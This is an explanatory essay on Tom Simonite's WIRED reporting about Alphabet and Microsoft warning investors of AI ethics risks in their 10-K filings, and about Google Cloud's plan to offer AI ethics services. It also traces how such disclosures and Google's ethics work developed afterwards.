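# Tom Simonite's WIRED reporting on AI ethics as a business risk and as a product

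## What are the two stories, and what background do they assume?

Tom Simonite is a technology journalist who reported on artificial intelligence for the American magazine WIRED from 2017 to 2022, when the large technology companies began to treat AI ethics as a business matter. In one story, he reported that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had started to warn investors that AI could bring it ethical and legal trouble. In another, he reported that Google planned to help its customers with the same kind of trouble, possibly for a fee. Both are short news pieces, and Simonite assumes readers already know about a handful of embarrassments at Google and Microsoft, what companies tell their investors and why, and how far Google trailed its rivals in selling computing power.

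Simonite joined WIRED in June 2017, was its senior writer on AI when he wrote both stories, and later became an editor there (Roush, 2022, *Simonite moves to editing role at Wired*). He came from MIT Technology Review, where he was San Francisco bureau chief, and had earlier spent five years writing and editing technology news at New Scientist (MIT Technology Review, *Tom Simonite*). The Washington Post hired him in June 2024 to edit its coverage of technology companies (Roush, 2024, *Washington Post hires Simonite as tech companies editor*). He now edits technology coverage for the Post from San Francisco, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's profile, *Tom Simonite*.

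The first story, "Google and Microsoft Warn That AI May Do Dumb Things", appeared in February 2019. According to a summary in the online magazine InsideHook, its main claim was that Alphabet had told investors in its latest annual report that AI could raise ethical and legal challenges and hurt its revenue, six months after Microsoft gave its own warning. The second story, "Google Offers to Help Others With the Tricky Ethics of AI", appeared on 28 August 2020. Simonite reported that Google's cloud division would launch AI ethics services before the end of the year, beginning with advice and training, and had not decided whether to charge for some of them.

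### The 10-K and its warnings

The annual report in the first story is a 10-K, which most companies listed in the United States must file each year with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets. It covers set topics in a set order, from the company's products to its audited accounts. According to the SEC's investor guide, *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, Item 1A, "Risk Factors", lists the most significant risks to the company or its securities, usually in order of importance. Some of these risks may be specific to the company, while others apply to its whole industry or the whole economy.

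Companies generally describe the risks in Item 1A without saying what they are doing about them. If a company warns about biased AI there but doesn't mention testing for bias, it may still do such testing. The SEC does not vouch for what a company writes, but the chief executive and the chief financial officer must certify the report. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements, and omissions that would make the rest misleading.

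The filing calendar explains much of Microsoft's six-month lead. Microsoft's financial year ends in June and it files its 10-K around the start of August, while Alphabet's year ends in December and it files in February. Alphabet's February 2019 report was its first 10-K since Microsoft's warning. Alphabet could have issued its own warning sooner in a quarterly report (10-Q), which also has a section for risk factors, but the difference in filing dates makes the gap weaker evidence that Alphabet was reluctant.

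Companies write risk factors because the SEC requires them to. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, traces the practice to 1964, when the agency advised sellers of "speculative" securities to explain in short paragraphs what made the offering speculative. The SEC turned that advice into a rule for all offerings in 1982 and extended it to annual and quarterly reports in 2005. Microsoft and Alphabet wrote their first AI warnings under a version called Item 503(c), whose text the legal educator PLI has reprinted. In it, the SEC asked for "the most significant factors" and told companies, "Do not present risks that could apply to any issuer or any offering."

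Companies padded their warnings anyway. The SEC has since moved the rule to Item 105, and in 2020 it changed the test to "material factors", meaning risks that a reasonable investor would think important when deciding whether to invest. The agency expected the change to produce warnings more specific to each company, and perhaps shorter ones, according to the National Law Review. The need for a change suggests that the older rule's flat prohibition had not worked.

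Companies keep padding their risk factors because the warnings help protect them from lawsuits. When a share price falls after bad news, shareholders may sue, claiming the company misled them about the danger, but a company that described the danger beforehand is much harder to sue. Eric Juergens, a corporate lawyer at Debevoise & Plimpton, likened risk factors to "a free insurance policy" in Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate*.

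Part of that insurance comes from a 1995 statute in which Congress created a "safe harbour", a set of conditions under which a company is not liable for a forward-looking statement that turns out wrong. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 78u–5* defines such statements to include forecasts of revenue and earnings, management's plans for products and services, and the assumptions behind them. One way to qualify is to label the statement as forward-looking and attach "meaningful cautionary statements" that identify important factors which could make the outcome differ. Without such a warning, the company is still protected unless the shareholders prove that an executive officer made or approved the statement with actual knowledge that it was false or misleading. These conditions are joined by "or", so the law as plainly worded protects a forecast with a good enough warning whatever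 the executive knew.

Suppose a company tells investors that it expects sales of a new AI product to grow by a fifth. Reporters then show that the product works badly for Black customers, buyers leave, and the shares drop. Shareholders who sue over the forecast will struggle if the company labelled it as a forecast and named biased AI among the things that could make it wrong. They have a stronger case if the company said it had already tested the product and found no bias, because that is a claim about the past, which the safe harbour does not cover. It also does not cover financial statements or initial public offerings. Congress limited it to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still bring its own case.

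The word "meaningful" ought to discourage boilerplate, standard wording so common across filings that readers learn little about the company from it. But a lawyer who cannot predict which danger will end in a lawsuit has good reason to list them all. Besides the statute, Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) points to the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, a judge-made rule under which clear warnings can neutralise optimistic statements. It also summarises a February 2026 speech in which Atkins, who chairs the SEC, complained that risk factors are "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers". He wanted companies to stop listing nearly every conceivable contingency and concentrate on risks more distinctive to their business, as Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026) reported.

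A new sentence about AI in a 10-K can therefore mean that executives now see a serious danger, or that their lawyers have seen a new kind of lawsuit. The wording alone rarely shows which, so it helps to know what had already happened to the company.

### What had gone wrong by then

In June 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos, an app that sorts pictures by what it detects in them, had labelled photos of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". He posted the result on Twitter, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, links to the post. Google apologised and stopped the app from detecting gorillas at all, which prevented the offensive label but did not fix the underlying error. When Simonite tested the app for WIRED in January 2018, searches for "gorilla", "chimp" and "monkey" still returned nothing, even though his test collection was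 full of animals.

An ordinary user found a racist slur in Google Photos without misusing the product. In contrast, people deliberately caused Microsoft's best-known embarrassment of those years. In March 2016 the company released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and they soon had it denying the Holocaust. Microsoft withdrew it after about 16 hours.

Both episodes were damaging, but they were anecdotes. Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, measured algorithmic bias in *Gender Shades* (2018). Algorithmic bias means that a computer system gives systematically worse results for some groups of people than for others. They tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. The usual test photographs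 were mostly of lighter-skinned faces, so a program could score well on them while failing on darker ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled their own set, with photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They graded each face on a six-step scale of skin tone that dermatologists use, grouped the grades into lighter and darker, and counted errors separately for men and women in each group.

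Microsoft's program misjudged 6.3 per cent of the faces overall. It made no errors on lighter-skinned men, but was wrong about 1.7 per cent of lighter-skinned women, 6.0 per cent of darker-skinned men and 20.8 per cent of darker-skinned women. A customer who asked only for the overall accuracy would not have known how often the program failed on darker-skinned women. Figures by sex alone would not have shown this either, since they combine the small error rate for lighter-skinned women with the much larger one for darker-skinned women.

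Later retellings often leave out the test's limits. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising who the person is, and the study did not measure how often the police would match a suspect to the wrong photograph. Microsoft announced in June 2018 that it had improved the program for darker-skinned faces, two months before it warned investors about flawed algorithms and biased data. In the second story, Simonite wrote that research like this had apparently helped to prompt IBM to withdraw its facial recognition service in 2020, amid protests over police brutality against Black people. Microsoft and Amazon then said that they would pause their own sales to law enforcement. Gebru later moved to Google, and Simonite wrote an account of her ejection from the company. The Post's editors singled out that account when they hired him.

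Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse surveillance imagery from drones, and Google supplied some of the technology. In the spring of 2018, thousands of Google employees protested, asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and to promise that Google would never build technology for war. More accurate software would have answered the complaint about Google Photos and most of what Buolamwini and Gebru found, but it would not have satisfied the Maven protesters, and might have troubled them more, because they objected to what the system was for.

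Google decided not to renew the contract, and on 7 June 2018 Pichai published its AI Principles, rules for the company's own use of AI that it has since revised. The original version listed seven aims, one of which was to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, and four kinds of application that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The document therefore addressed both complaints about faulty products and complaints about objectionable purposes. Google did not give up all military work. Later that year it acknowledged that it had tested a search engine built to comply with Chinese censorship, and said it would not sell facial recognition for the time being because of the risk of abuse.

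Google set up an internal ethics review to check planned products and customer deals against its AI principles. *Responsible AI*, Google's update a year after the announcement, describes two reviews. One concerned AI Hub, where organisations could share ready-made models. Google could not vet everything that outsiders would publish there, so the reviewers relied on terms of service and on users to report problems such as unfair bias. The other concerned a research paper on a speech system that could adapt quickly to a new speaker's voice and so might help someone impersonate another person. The reviewers judged the danger small because the method needed better recordings than people usually find online and listeners could still tell the copy from the original.

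Google went ahead in both cases. The company picked these examples for a public account of itself, so they are a poor guide to how often a review stopped anything, though Simonite reported in the second story that Google and Microsoft had both turned business away on ethical grounds. InsideHook noted that Microsoft had started an internal AI ethics board in 2016 and that it had blocked some contracts. Google also reported that thousands of employees had completed training in machine-learning fairness and that it had piloted ethics courses in four offices, so by the summer of 2020 it had material it could teach to others.

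### Google's place in the cloud market

The customers for that teaching were to come from Google Cloud. In cloud computing, a company rents processing power, storage and software over the internet and pays for what it uses, instead of buying and running its own machines. The provider can also rent out finished AI tools, such as ones that label images or transcribe speech. A bank or retailer can then use AI without training a model or knowing much about how the model goes wrong.

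Amazon had dominated this market from the beginning, and Simonite noted in WIRED in August 2020 that Google was a distant third, behind Amazon and Microsoft. Google could not easily win customers on scale, but it had a strong name in AI research and presented that expertise as its advantage over both. Advice on ethics fitted this pitch, since customers might value it from the company that knew the technology best. Simonite suggested the name "ethics as a service" if the idea caught on, after "software as a service", the industry's term for programs that customers rent over the internet.

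## What did Google and Microsoft tell investors, and did such warnings become routine?

Simonite began the 2019 story with an Alphabet earnings call. The company had taken in $39.3 billion in the quarter, 22 per cent more than a year earlier. Sundar Pichai gave some of the credit to machine learning, which he said had helped Google match advertisements more closely to what consumers wanted. The next day, Alphabet warned in its 10-K for 2018 that the same technology could cause it ethical and legal trouble, which Pichai had not mentioned on the call.

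The contrast is weak evidence that Alphabet was hiding anything, though it makes a good opening. Executives use earnings calls to promote the company, lawyers use risk factors to list dangers, and Alphabet published the warning within a day. Alphabet's *Form 10-K* for 2018 also contains both promotion and warning. In the business section, the company credited machine learning with letting users search for "people and events in Google Photos", the app that had labelled two Black people as gorillas. Four pages later it warned about AI, without mentioning the Photos incident or any other.

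In that one-sentence warning, Alphabet wrote that new products, including those that use AI, "can raise new or exacerbate existing ethical, technological, legal, and other challenges", which might damage its brands, reduce demand and lower its revenue. Simonite compared it with a longer passage from Microsoft's *Form 10-K* for the year to June 2018: "AI algorithms may be flawed. Datasets may be insufficient or contain biased information." Microsoft added that controversial data practices, its own or other companies', could make people less willing to accept AI. It expected such problems to expose it to competitive harm, legal liability and damage to its reputation.

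When Simonite asked about the warnings, Google declined to elaborate on its filings and Microsoft did not respond to questions about timing. He therefore reported when the warnings appeared but not why, and wrote that Alphabet's reasons were unclear.

He then looked at two other companies that had invested heavily in AI. Amazon had just added the technology to its risk factors, but only under a heading about government regulation. It wrote that it was uncertain how existing laws on matters such as libel, data protection and privacy applied to AI, and it did not mention that its algorithms might be biased. Simonite found this ironic, because Amazon had just invited some government rules on facial recognition, a technology it had pitched to the police.

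IBM's latest annual report when Simonite wrote, for 2017, contained no warning about AI, although IBM used it to claim that it led the market for AI software and was a pioneer of data ethics. Comparing IBM with Microsoft and Alphabet is a little unfair, because IBM wrote the report before either company issued a warning. Simonite noted that IBM's next report was due within weeks.

Simonite relied on David Larcker, who directed Stanford's Corporate Governance Research Initiative, to explain why these warnings matter. Larcker said that investors and competitors read risk factors to get a sense of what is on management's mind. They learn almost nothing from a danger that almost every company lists, such as an economic slowdown, but they can learn more from an unusual one or from a difference between similar companies. By this standard, AI warnings were worth noticing in 2019 because few companies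 gave them, and each new one would make the next less informative.

### Inside the filings

Simonite quoted Alphabet's sentence in full but did not describe the passage around it. The sentence appears in the company's first risk factor, under the heading "We face intense competition", where ethical trouble is one of several reasons a new product might fail. Customers may also not need the product, Alphabet may launch it at the wrong time, or a rival may offer something better. The passage contains nothing about bias, discrimination or surveillance.

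Microsoft gave AI its own heading and a full paragraph, which shows that somebody at the company had thought about how AI fails. The paragraph names bad data and flawed algorithms, specific causes that an investor could ask the company about, whereas "ethical challenges" could mean almost anything. But the paragraph is next to last in Item 1A, and companies usually list their risks in order of importance, so the separate heading does not show that Microsoft ranked AI among its gravest dangers.

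Simonite's story leaves out the plainest ethical statement in either filing. Just after the lines he quoted, Microsoft wrote that "some AI scenarios present ethical issues" and warned that its reputation could suffer if it offered products that were "controversial because of their impact on human rights, privacy, employment" or other social matters. The quoted lines, like WIRED's headline about AI that "may do dumb things", concern software that does its job badly. The omitted lines also cover software that works as intended but that people still object to. The Google employees who protested against Project Maven were objecting to software of this kind.

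In the next risk factor, on its reputation and brands, Microsoft warned that it could be hurt by "backlash" over its product decisions from employees, as well as from customers, governments and advocacy groups. It filed this about two months after Google published its AI Principles in response to a revolt by its own employees. The filing doesn't link the two events, and its wording covers far more than AI, but the warning is closer to what had just happened to Google than Alphabet's own 10-K sentence about AI.

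Like Amazon, Microsoft also warned about regulation. In a passage on the laws that apply to its products, it wrote that new legislation or regulation "could also emerge in the area of AI", raising its costs or restricting its opportunities. Simonite presented Amazon as the company that feared regulation and Microsoft as one that feared bias, but Microsoft had warned about both, and Amazon differed only in not mentioning bias.

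The Verge's *Google and Microsoft warn investors that bad AI could harm their brand*, which credited WIRED with the discovery, quoted Microsoft's passage on ethics in full. It found the disclosures unsurprising, since companies use risk factors to cover even the most obvious ways a business could go wrong. It also said that neither Amazon nor Facebook had mentioned AI risk in its latest 10-K. Simonite had quoted Amazon doing so, though only in connection with the law. Both accounts can be right if uncertainty about regulation does not count as an AI risk. Anyone counting AI warnings across hundreds of companies also has to decide whether it does.

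### How new the warnings were

Simonite reported that Alphabet's warning first appeared in the 10-K for 2018, and the previous year's filing supports this. The 10-K for 2017 has an earlier version of the sentence in the same place, under the same heading. In it, Alphabet wrote that new products "can sometimes present new and difficult technological and legal challenges" and listed the same consequences: damage to its brands, to demand and to revenue. A year later, the company added the word "ethical" and a reference to AI and machine learning, and dropped "sometimes".

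Simonite thought that Alphabet's disclosure read like a trimmed version of Microsoft's. The 2017 text suggests instead that somebody updated a stock sentence Alphabet already had. Microsoft's warning may have prompted the update, but Alphabet borrowed little of its wording. The edit is still informative, because Alphabet's lawyers chose AI as the example from among the company's new technologies and decided that "technological and legal" no longer covered the problems AI could cause.

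Microsoft's warning was a bigger change. Its 10-K for the year to June 2017 had mentioned AI among the risk factors, but as part of a strategy that might not attract enough customers. Microsoft hoped to grow by offering "an intelligent cloud and an intelligent edge infused with AI". Darrow (2017) noted in Fortune that this phrase, new that year, had replaced the company's earlier talk of a "mobile-first, cloud-first world". Microsoft put AI at the centre of its plans in August 2017 and warned investors about it twelve months later.

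Other journalists reported Microsoft's warning in August 2018, six months before Simonite's story. CNBC covered it, as did the trade publication CRN in *Microsoft Warns That Artificial Intelligence, Trade Policies May Present Risks To Business*. CRN quoted the passage on human rights, privacy and employment, and said that Microsoft had never before discussed AI in such detail among its risk factors. Microsoft did not answer CRN's questions either.

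VentureBeat found the change in a Microsoft earnings release, where the list of factors that could affect results had grown from 24 items to 27. The new ones concerned AI, the internet of things (everyday devices connected to a network) and damage to the company's reputation. VentureBeat thought the mention of AI was unusual but "long overdue". Business Insider's *Microsoft warns investors that its artificial intelligence tech could go awry* found the same language in a quarterly report and credited Dave Gershgorn of Quartz with noticing it.

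Simonite gave the date of Microsoft's warning and did not present it as a discovery. He added Alphabet's sentence and the comparison between companies. By Larcker's reasoning, the comparison was more useful, because a reader of one filing cannot tell an unusual risk from a common one.

### How the warnings spread

Larcker also said that as a technology becomes important to business, it tends to appear in many companies' risk disclosures, which he called "the natural progression of things". Cybersecurity had gone from a rare entry to a formality, he said, and AI might be next.

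He was right that such warnings would spread. By July 2024 more than a dozen of the biggest American technology companies had told the SEC that AI could hurt their finances, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Cointelegraph's *Microsoft, Google and others warn AI may threaten business*. They included Adobe, Dell, Nvidia, Oracle, Uber and Meta. Five years earlier, when Meta was still called Facebook, The Verge had found no AI risk listed in its 10-K. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Warn of AI Risks in Recent Regulatory Filings* (2024) described the dangers as reputational harm, legal liability and closer attention from regulators, much the same ones Microsoft had listed in 2018.

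The market-research company AlphaSense put the number of large companies with AI warnings at 418 for 2025, far too many for such warnings to be unusual. The total is less useful for judging whether companies now warn about ethics in particular. A company may list AI as a risk because it fears that its software discriminates, that a competitor has better software, or, like Amazon in 2019, that the law is unclear.

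As such warnings became common, Alphabet kept the sentence that Simonite had noticed, with small changes. In its 10-K for 2025, the company writes that products that use AI "raise ethical, technological, legal, regulatory, and other challenges", whereas it earlier wrote that they "can raise" them. It has also moved the sentence from the risk factor on competition to one on its growing investment in new businesses, where it follows several paragraphs on the cost of data centres, devices and cloud services.

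Alphabet has also added a separate risk factor on AI, and this one does resemble Microsoft's. Microsoft's heading in 2018 warned of "reputational harm or liability" from issues in the use of AI, while Alphabet's in the 10-K for 2025 warns of "reputational harm and increased liability exposure" from issues in its development and use. Microsoft also warned about the effect of its products on "human rights, privacy, employment, or other social issues". Alphabet's list differs only in the last word, "concerns". Alphabet's lawyers may have worked from Microsoft's text or from another company's adaptation of it. Either way, the resemblance Simonite saw in 2019 is much stronger now.

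Alphabet's new risk factor borrows its framing but adds harms that Microsoft did not mention in 2018, including defamation, copyright and other intellectual property disputes, inaccurate output and dangers to children. Alphabet also tells investors that it has spent heavily on testing and maintaining its products but may not find all failures "before they arise". It puts all this under "Risks Related to our Industry", and the older sentence about ethical challenges under "Risks Specific to our Company". The older sentence is vaguer, so a reader who relied on the headings would look for Alphabet's particular problems in the wrong section.

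Other companies now also share Amazon's worry about the law. Alphabet devotes a long entry to AI legislation, citing the European Union's AI Act, new safety laws in California and New York, and more than 1,000 AI-related bills that American state legislatures considered in 2025. In 2018 Microsoft said only that such rules "could" emerge.

### Information or boilerplate?

Risk factors protect companies as well as warning investors, the Autonomy Institute (2025) notes in a report on 500 leading American companies, so a company can benefit from a risk factor that tells investors very little. Risk disclosures are also long, averaging 13 pages in recent filings by Fortune 500 companies, according to *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), an academic study of AI disclosures in 10-Ks.

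The SEC has not been satisfied with the results. According to the same study, Gary Gensler, then the agency's chair, repeatedly warned companies against "AI-washing", meaning exaggerated or misleading claims about their use of AI, and asked for disclosures better tailored to each business. In a review of disclosures in 2024, the SEC said it expected companies in the following year to define what they mean by AI, back up their claims about it and describe more of the risks particular to themselves. It presumably asked for the last of these because companies were not already doing it.

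Even so, a routine warning can become informative again when a company changes it. The best example is in Microsoft's recent filings. In its *Risk Factors* for the year to June 2025, Microsoft still treated ethical trouble as hypothetical, as it had in 2018. It warned that its reputation and finances could suffer "if we enable or offer" AI products that had unintended consequences or went against its own responsible AI policies. In the 10-K it filed in July 2026, Microsoft dropped the "if" and wrote: "We have experienced, and expect to continue to experience, instances" in which its AI produced unintended consequences, customers used it in unforeseen ways, or it operated in a manner "inconsistent with our responsible AI policies and practices".

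This change of tense is an admission, and a reader who saw only the 2026 filing could easily miss it near the end of a long paragraph. Much of the surrounding text has hardly changed in eight years. Microsoft still warns that datasets may be "insufficient" or contain biased information, and it still lists human rights, privacy and employment. It also removed a hopeful sentence, present in both 2018 and 2025, about a future in which AI helps its customers be more productive, and added a warning that people may come to depend on AI companions in ways that harm them.

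The earlier conditional wording was awkward from the start because some of the problems had already occurred. When Microsoft wrote in 2018 that algorithms "may be flawed", Buolamwini and Gebru had already measured the flaws in its face-analysis program, and Microsoft had announced a fix. Alphabet wrote that AI "can raise" ethical challenges more than three years after the Google Photos incident. Neither statement was false, but an investor who relied on them would have thought such problems had not yet happened. Microsoft's new wording corrects that impression but does not describe any specific instances.

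Microsoft is more precise about cybersecurity in the same 10-K. It describes an attack that began in late November 2023, in which hackers working for a foreign state got into an old test account by guessing passwords, then reached company email accounts and some source code. Microsoft had already reported the attack to the SEC in January 2024, and it tells investors that the damage to its reputation and customer relationships may continue. AI has followed cybersecurity into routine disclosure, as Larcker expected, but Microsoft's section on AI doesn't describe an actual incident or mention any date, product or customer.

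## What did Google Cloud plan to offer, and what did it deliver?

In August 2020, Simonite reported in WIRED that Google Cloud planned to launch ethics training before the end of the year. It would teach how to spot ethical problems in AI systems, similar to a course Google Cloud gave its own employees, and how to write and apply ethics guidelines. Google Cloud might later review or audit customers' projects, for example by checking whether a lending algorithm was biased against some demographic groups. Google had not decided whether to charge for some of these services.

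Simonite's source was Tracy Frey, who worked on AI strategy at Google Cloud. She said customers who relied on Google for AI had begun asking for help with ethics too, and Google had already given some to the bank HSBC, among others. Simonite did not describe what Google did for HSBC, so the example is evidence of demand but gives little idea of what the services would involve.

Frey did not want Google to sound like "the moral police". Her team was still working out how to advise customers without dictating their choices or taking on responsibility for them. That is fairly easy with a course, since customers still make their own decisions after their staff take it. An audit is harder because the customer can cite its verdict afterward, which may be why Google left audits for later.

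Google also had to offer something customers could not already get for free. Google, Facebook and Microsoft had all released tools, often free, for checking an AI system's reliability and fairness. IBM had one with a "Check fairness" button, which looked for troubling correlations between a system's output and attributes such as ethnicity or zip code. A bank could use such a tool to find that its software turned down more applicants from certain neighbourhoods, but it would still have to decide whether the difference was justified and what to do about it. Google was proposing to help with such decisions.

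Four days after the story appeared, Frey argued on Google Cloud's blog that this work made commercial sense, but she announced no new service. In *Taking care of business with Responsible AI* (2020), she cited a survey in which over 90 per cent of executives reported ethical issues when adopting an AI system, and 40 per cent of those had abandoned the project. Google Cloud earns nothing from abandoned projects, so Google had a financial reason to help customers resolve their doubts.

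Frey also listed lessons she often shared with organisations that wanted to apply their own principles. One was that no checklist could separate acceptable uses of AI from unacceptable ones, because the answer depends on the technology, the data and the setting. Another was that alignment with principles is "often unquantifiable, subjective, culturally relative". She called certifying a product as perfect "an unreachable goal". The advice is sensible, but it would make an audit hard to sell, because a customer who pays for one usually wants a clear result.

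### Doubts about the seller

Brian Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, doubted that a company trying to make money from AI was the best guide to restraining it. He told WIRED that such companies are "legally compelled to make money". He accepted that profit and ethics can be compatible, but thought the need for profit might make some decisions less ethical. Green slightly overstated the law, since American company directors have wide discretion over how they pursue profit, but his argument depends only on the commercial pressure, which is real.

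Frey replied that Google and its customers have an incentive to use AI ethically, because people will not accept the technology widely unless it works well. She cited IBM, which withdrew from facial recognition after research exposed such software's errors on darker skin. The example supports her claim that bad AI can lose its market, but it took outside researchers and nationwide protests to make IBM withdraw. The incentive is weaker when the people harmed are not the people paying. A lender may never notice the good borrowers its software wrongly rejects, and those borrowers are not Google's customers.

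Green's objection applies more strongly to audits than to training. Google Cloud earns money when customers run AI on its machines, so an honest auditor there would sometimes have to advise customers to spend less with Google. Simonite made a similar point at the end of his main account, writing that Google would have to persuade companies to slow down when they had come to it to move faster.

The Next Web's *Google says it's going to sell ethics advice to AI companies* (2020) was much ruder, listing Google's own scandals and comparing the plan to a "protection racket". It also argued, more seriously, that businesses want somebody to blame if their algorithms turn out to be biased, and that a customer who had paid Google for a check could blame Google. Frey hoped to avoid this responsibility. The headline went further than Simonite, who had reported only that Google might charge.

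Biometric Update's *AI regrets, Google has had a few* made the same leap, reporting that executives had agreed to begin selling Google's insights. It called the WIRED story "exclusive, if thin" and complained that the story gave no prices or start date, though Simonite had reported that the first services would arrive by the end of the year. The article said Google's advice might offer some buyers a "legal fig leaf". It also noted that Google had appointed a panel of outside experts on AI ethics in 2019 and dissolved it two weeks later, after employees objected to its membership. It suggested that advice on ethics should be left to consultants and business schools.

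### What caution cost in celebrity recognition

Simonite closed with a case in which Google had followed its own advice. In late 2019 it launched a facial recognition service that identified only celebrities, mainly to help companies search large film and television collections. The ethical review and design process took 18 months. Google consulted civil rights leaders and fixed a problem in the training data that had made the software less accurate for some Black male actors. By the time Google's service launched, Amazon had been offering a similar one to all its customers for more than two years.

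The dates support him. *Amazon's Latest Software Can Identify Celebrities, Even Jeff Bezos* (Darrow, 2017) reported Amazon's launch on 8 June 2017. Google's product managers announced theirs nearly 29 months later, on 30 October 2019, in *Celebrity Recognition now available to approved media & entertainment customers* (Barnes and Schwartz).

The review can explain only part of the gap. If the 18 months ended at the launch, they began around the end of April 2018, when Amazon's service was already almost 11 months old. They also included design work, which any product needs. Caution may explain the delay before those 18 months too. According to Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020), customers in several industries had asked for facial recognition, but Google held back because of the potential for harm. It decided only in 2018 to offer the technology, in a few narrowly defined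 situations.

Google also greatly narrowed the product. It commissioned a human rights assessment from BSR, a non-profit that advises companies, and BSR warned that customers might use the software for surveillance. Google therefore limited it to professionally produced material and to a fixed list of people who make their living in the public eye. Customers could not add names, even for private use, and had to pass a manual review to show that they were established media companies or their partners. Celebrities on the list could ask Google to remove them.

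Barnes and Schwartz wrote that Google's list included thousands of actors and athletes. Amazon's list covered hundreds of thousands of people, including politicians and business leaders, and customers only had to call a function in their code to use it, as Barr explained in *Amazon Rekognition Update*. Amazon had a rule that customers should use the feature only where they expected a known celebrity to appear, VentureBeat noted, but it did not vet customers first.

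In *Google's Human Rights by Design*, Allison-Hope, Darnton and Lee (2019) judged that Google's limits gave it "a firm basis to reduce risks to human rights". They worked for BSR, which Google had hired, so their verdict isn't independent, but the limits are specific enough for readers to judge. They also argued that media companies using such tools should assess the human rights risks themselves. Google's planned training could have helped customers do so.

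No published figure shows how much business Google lost by waiting or by turning customers away. Google has since stopped offering celebrity recognition in both still images and video. The still-image version closed on 16 September 2025, a year after Google announced the closure, according to Google Cloud. The video version closed the same day, according to Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence API Deprecations*. Google will shut the whole video service in September 2027 and recommends its Gemini models instead, so it may simply have been retiring older products. Amazon still lists celebrity recognition in AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*.

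### From workshops to a public course

Google reported that by the end of 2020 it had held workshops on responsible AI for cloud customers in the United States and Britain, where it shared its free tools with seven clients in healthcare, banking and education. Google wrote that these had led to "technology pilots", but did not name the clients or describe the results. Once the training was complete, Google would offer it free through its programme for partners, the companies that help customers install and use Google Cloud.

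This is less than Simonite had led readers to expect by then. The workshops existed, but Google was still finishing the training. It described the workshops as sessions on tools and did not mention help with writing guidelines. They are one entry in a long table of outreach that also lists coding camps and academic events.

Google was training its own staff on a much larger scale, with more than 10,000 employees having taken a course on applying the AI Principles by the end of 2020. In its 2021 update, Google wrote that this training remained mandatory for Google Cloud employees who deal with customers. The training may have improved the informal advice customers received, but Google did not mention selling them ethics services.

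The same update describes something close to the audits Frey had discussed, but for Google's own teams. A group called ProFair, short for "product fairness", tested products from the user's point of view. It ran focus groups and tried to provoke biased results, and Google Cloud was among the divisions that used it. Google therefore had people who could do this work, but when it reported a year later that the number of ProFair consultations had doubled, it still wasn't offering them to customers.

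The training for outsiders arrived in 2022, when Google announced a course for partners and customers called "Applying AI Principles with Google Cloud" in *An update on our work in responsible innovation*. Google also added responsible AI to the requirements for partners seeking its machine learning specialisation, which gave them a commercial reason to learn the material.

A version of the course on the teaching platform Coursera covers most of what Frey had promised. It takes about two hours and requires no experience. Students learn to make a business case for responsible AI, to ask questions that help identify a project's possible harms, and to set up and run reviews in their own organisation. Google has enrolled 39,660 people there, though that figure does not show how many finished or changed anything at work. The course is open to the general public as well as to partners, so it is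 much less tailored than the advice a bank might want.

Google reviews the ethics of some customers' projects to decide what it is willing to build, though these reviews may also protect the customer. They cover deals in which Google would build custom AI, and take place well before anyone signs. In a 2023 paper on securing AI, Google still described risk assessments of its own products and of early-stage custom work with customers. The reviews do not cover a lending model that a bank develops by itself on Google's machines.

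The "ethics as a service" that Simonite imagined does not seem to have appeared. There is no public evidence that Google Cloud has ever sold an ethics audit as a separately priced service. Its updates for 2020, 2021 and 2022 do not mention one, and neither do its later descriptions of its reviews and training. Google may have done such work privately as part of a larger consulting contract.

Google now presents responsible AI mainly as a quality of what it already sells. In *New services to help enterprises adopt AI from Google Cloud Consulting*, Moore (2025) mentioned safety as part of delivering AI projects and earning a return on them. In a paper on trusted AI that August, Google Cloud (2025) listed responsible AI practices beside privacy controls and indemnification, a promise to cover certain costs if somebody sues a customer over intellectual property. Google thereby accepts some responsibility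 for what happens to its customers, but only for a legal risk that lawyers can define in a contract.

Google Cloud also underwent an outside audit and obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. It tells customers that this gives them "further assurance" about its services. The certificate covers only Google's own management of AI, so customers still have to examine what they build.

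Consultants have taken up much of the advisory work, as Biometric Update thought they should. PwC's *AI offerings on Google Cloud* includes guidance on AI governance, the rules and oversight an organisation applies to its AI. According to Google Cloud's *Deloitte Accelerates AI Transformation on Gemini Enterprise* (2026), Deloitte set up a practice in April 2026 to build AI agents with Google's technology, and manages risks under its own "Trustworthy AI" framework. This arrangement spares Google from acting as the moral police, but it only partly addresses Green's concern, because the consultants also earn money when the projects go ahead.

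### Google's standing as an adviser

In December 2020, Google forced out Timnit Gebru, its best-known AI ethics researcher. It had hoped to launch its ethics services by that month. Gebru, who co-wrote the 2018 study of face-analysis software, led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. The team was part of the research division, but Google Cloud had used its work. The team invented Model Cards, short public summaries of how well an algorithm performs and where it fails, and helped shape the limits on celebrity recognition.

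The dispute began with a paper on the dangers of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Megan Kacholia, a Google vice president, told Gebru to retract it or remove the names of its Google authors. In *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, Simonite (2021) reconstructed what followed. Gebru offered to take her name off if Google explained who had reviewed the paper and how, and set up a more open process for later research. Otherwise she would leave after making sure her team was stable. She also wrote to an internal mailing list accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices". Kacholia rejected the offer and replied: "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects."

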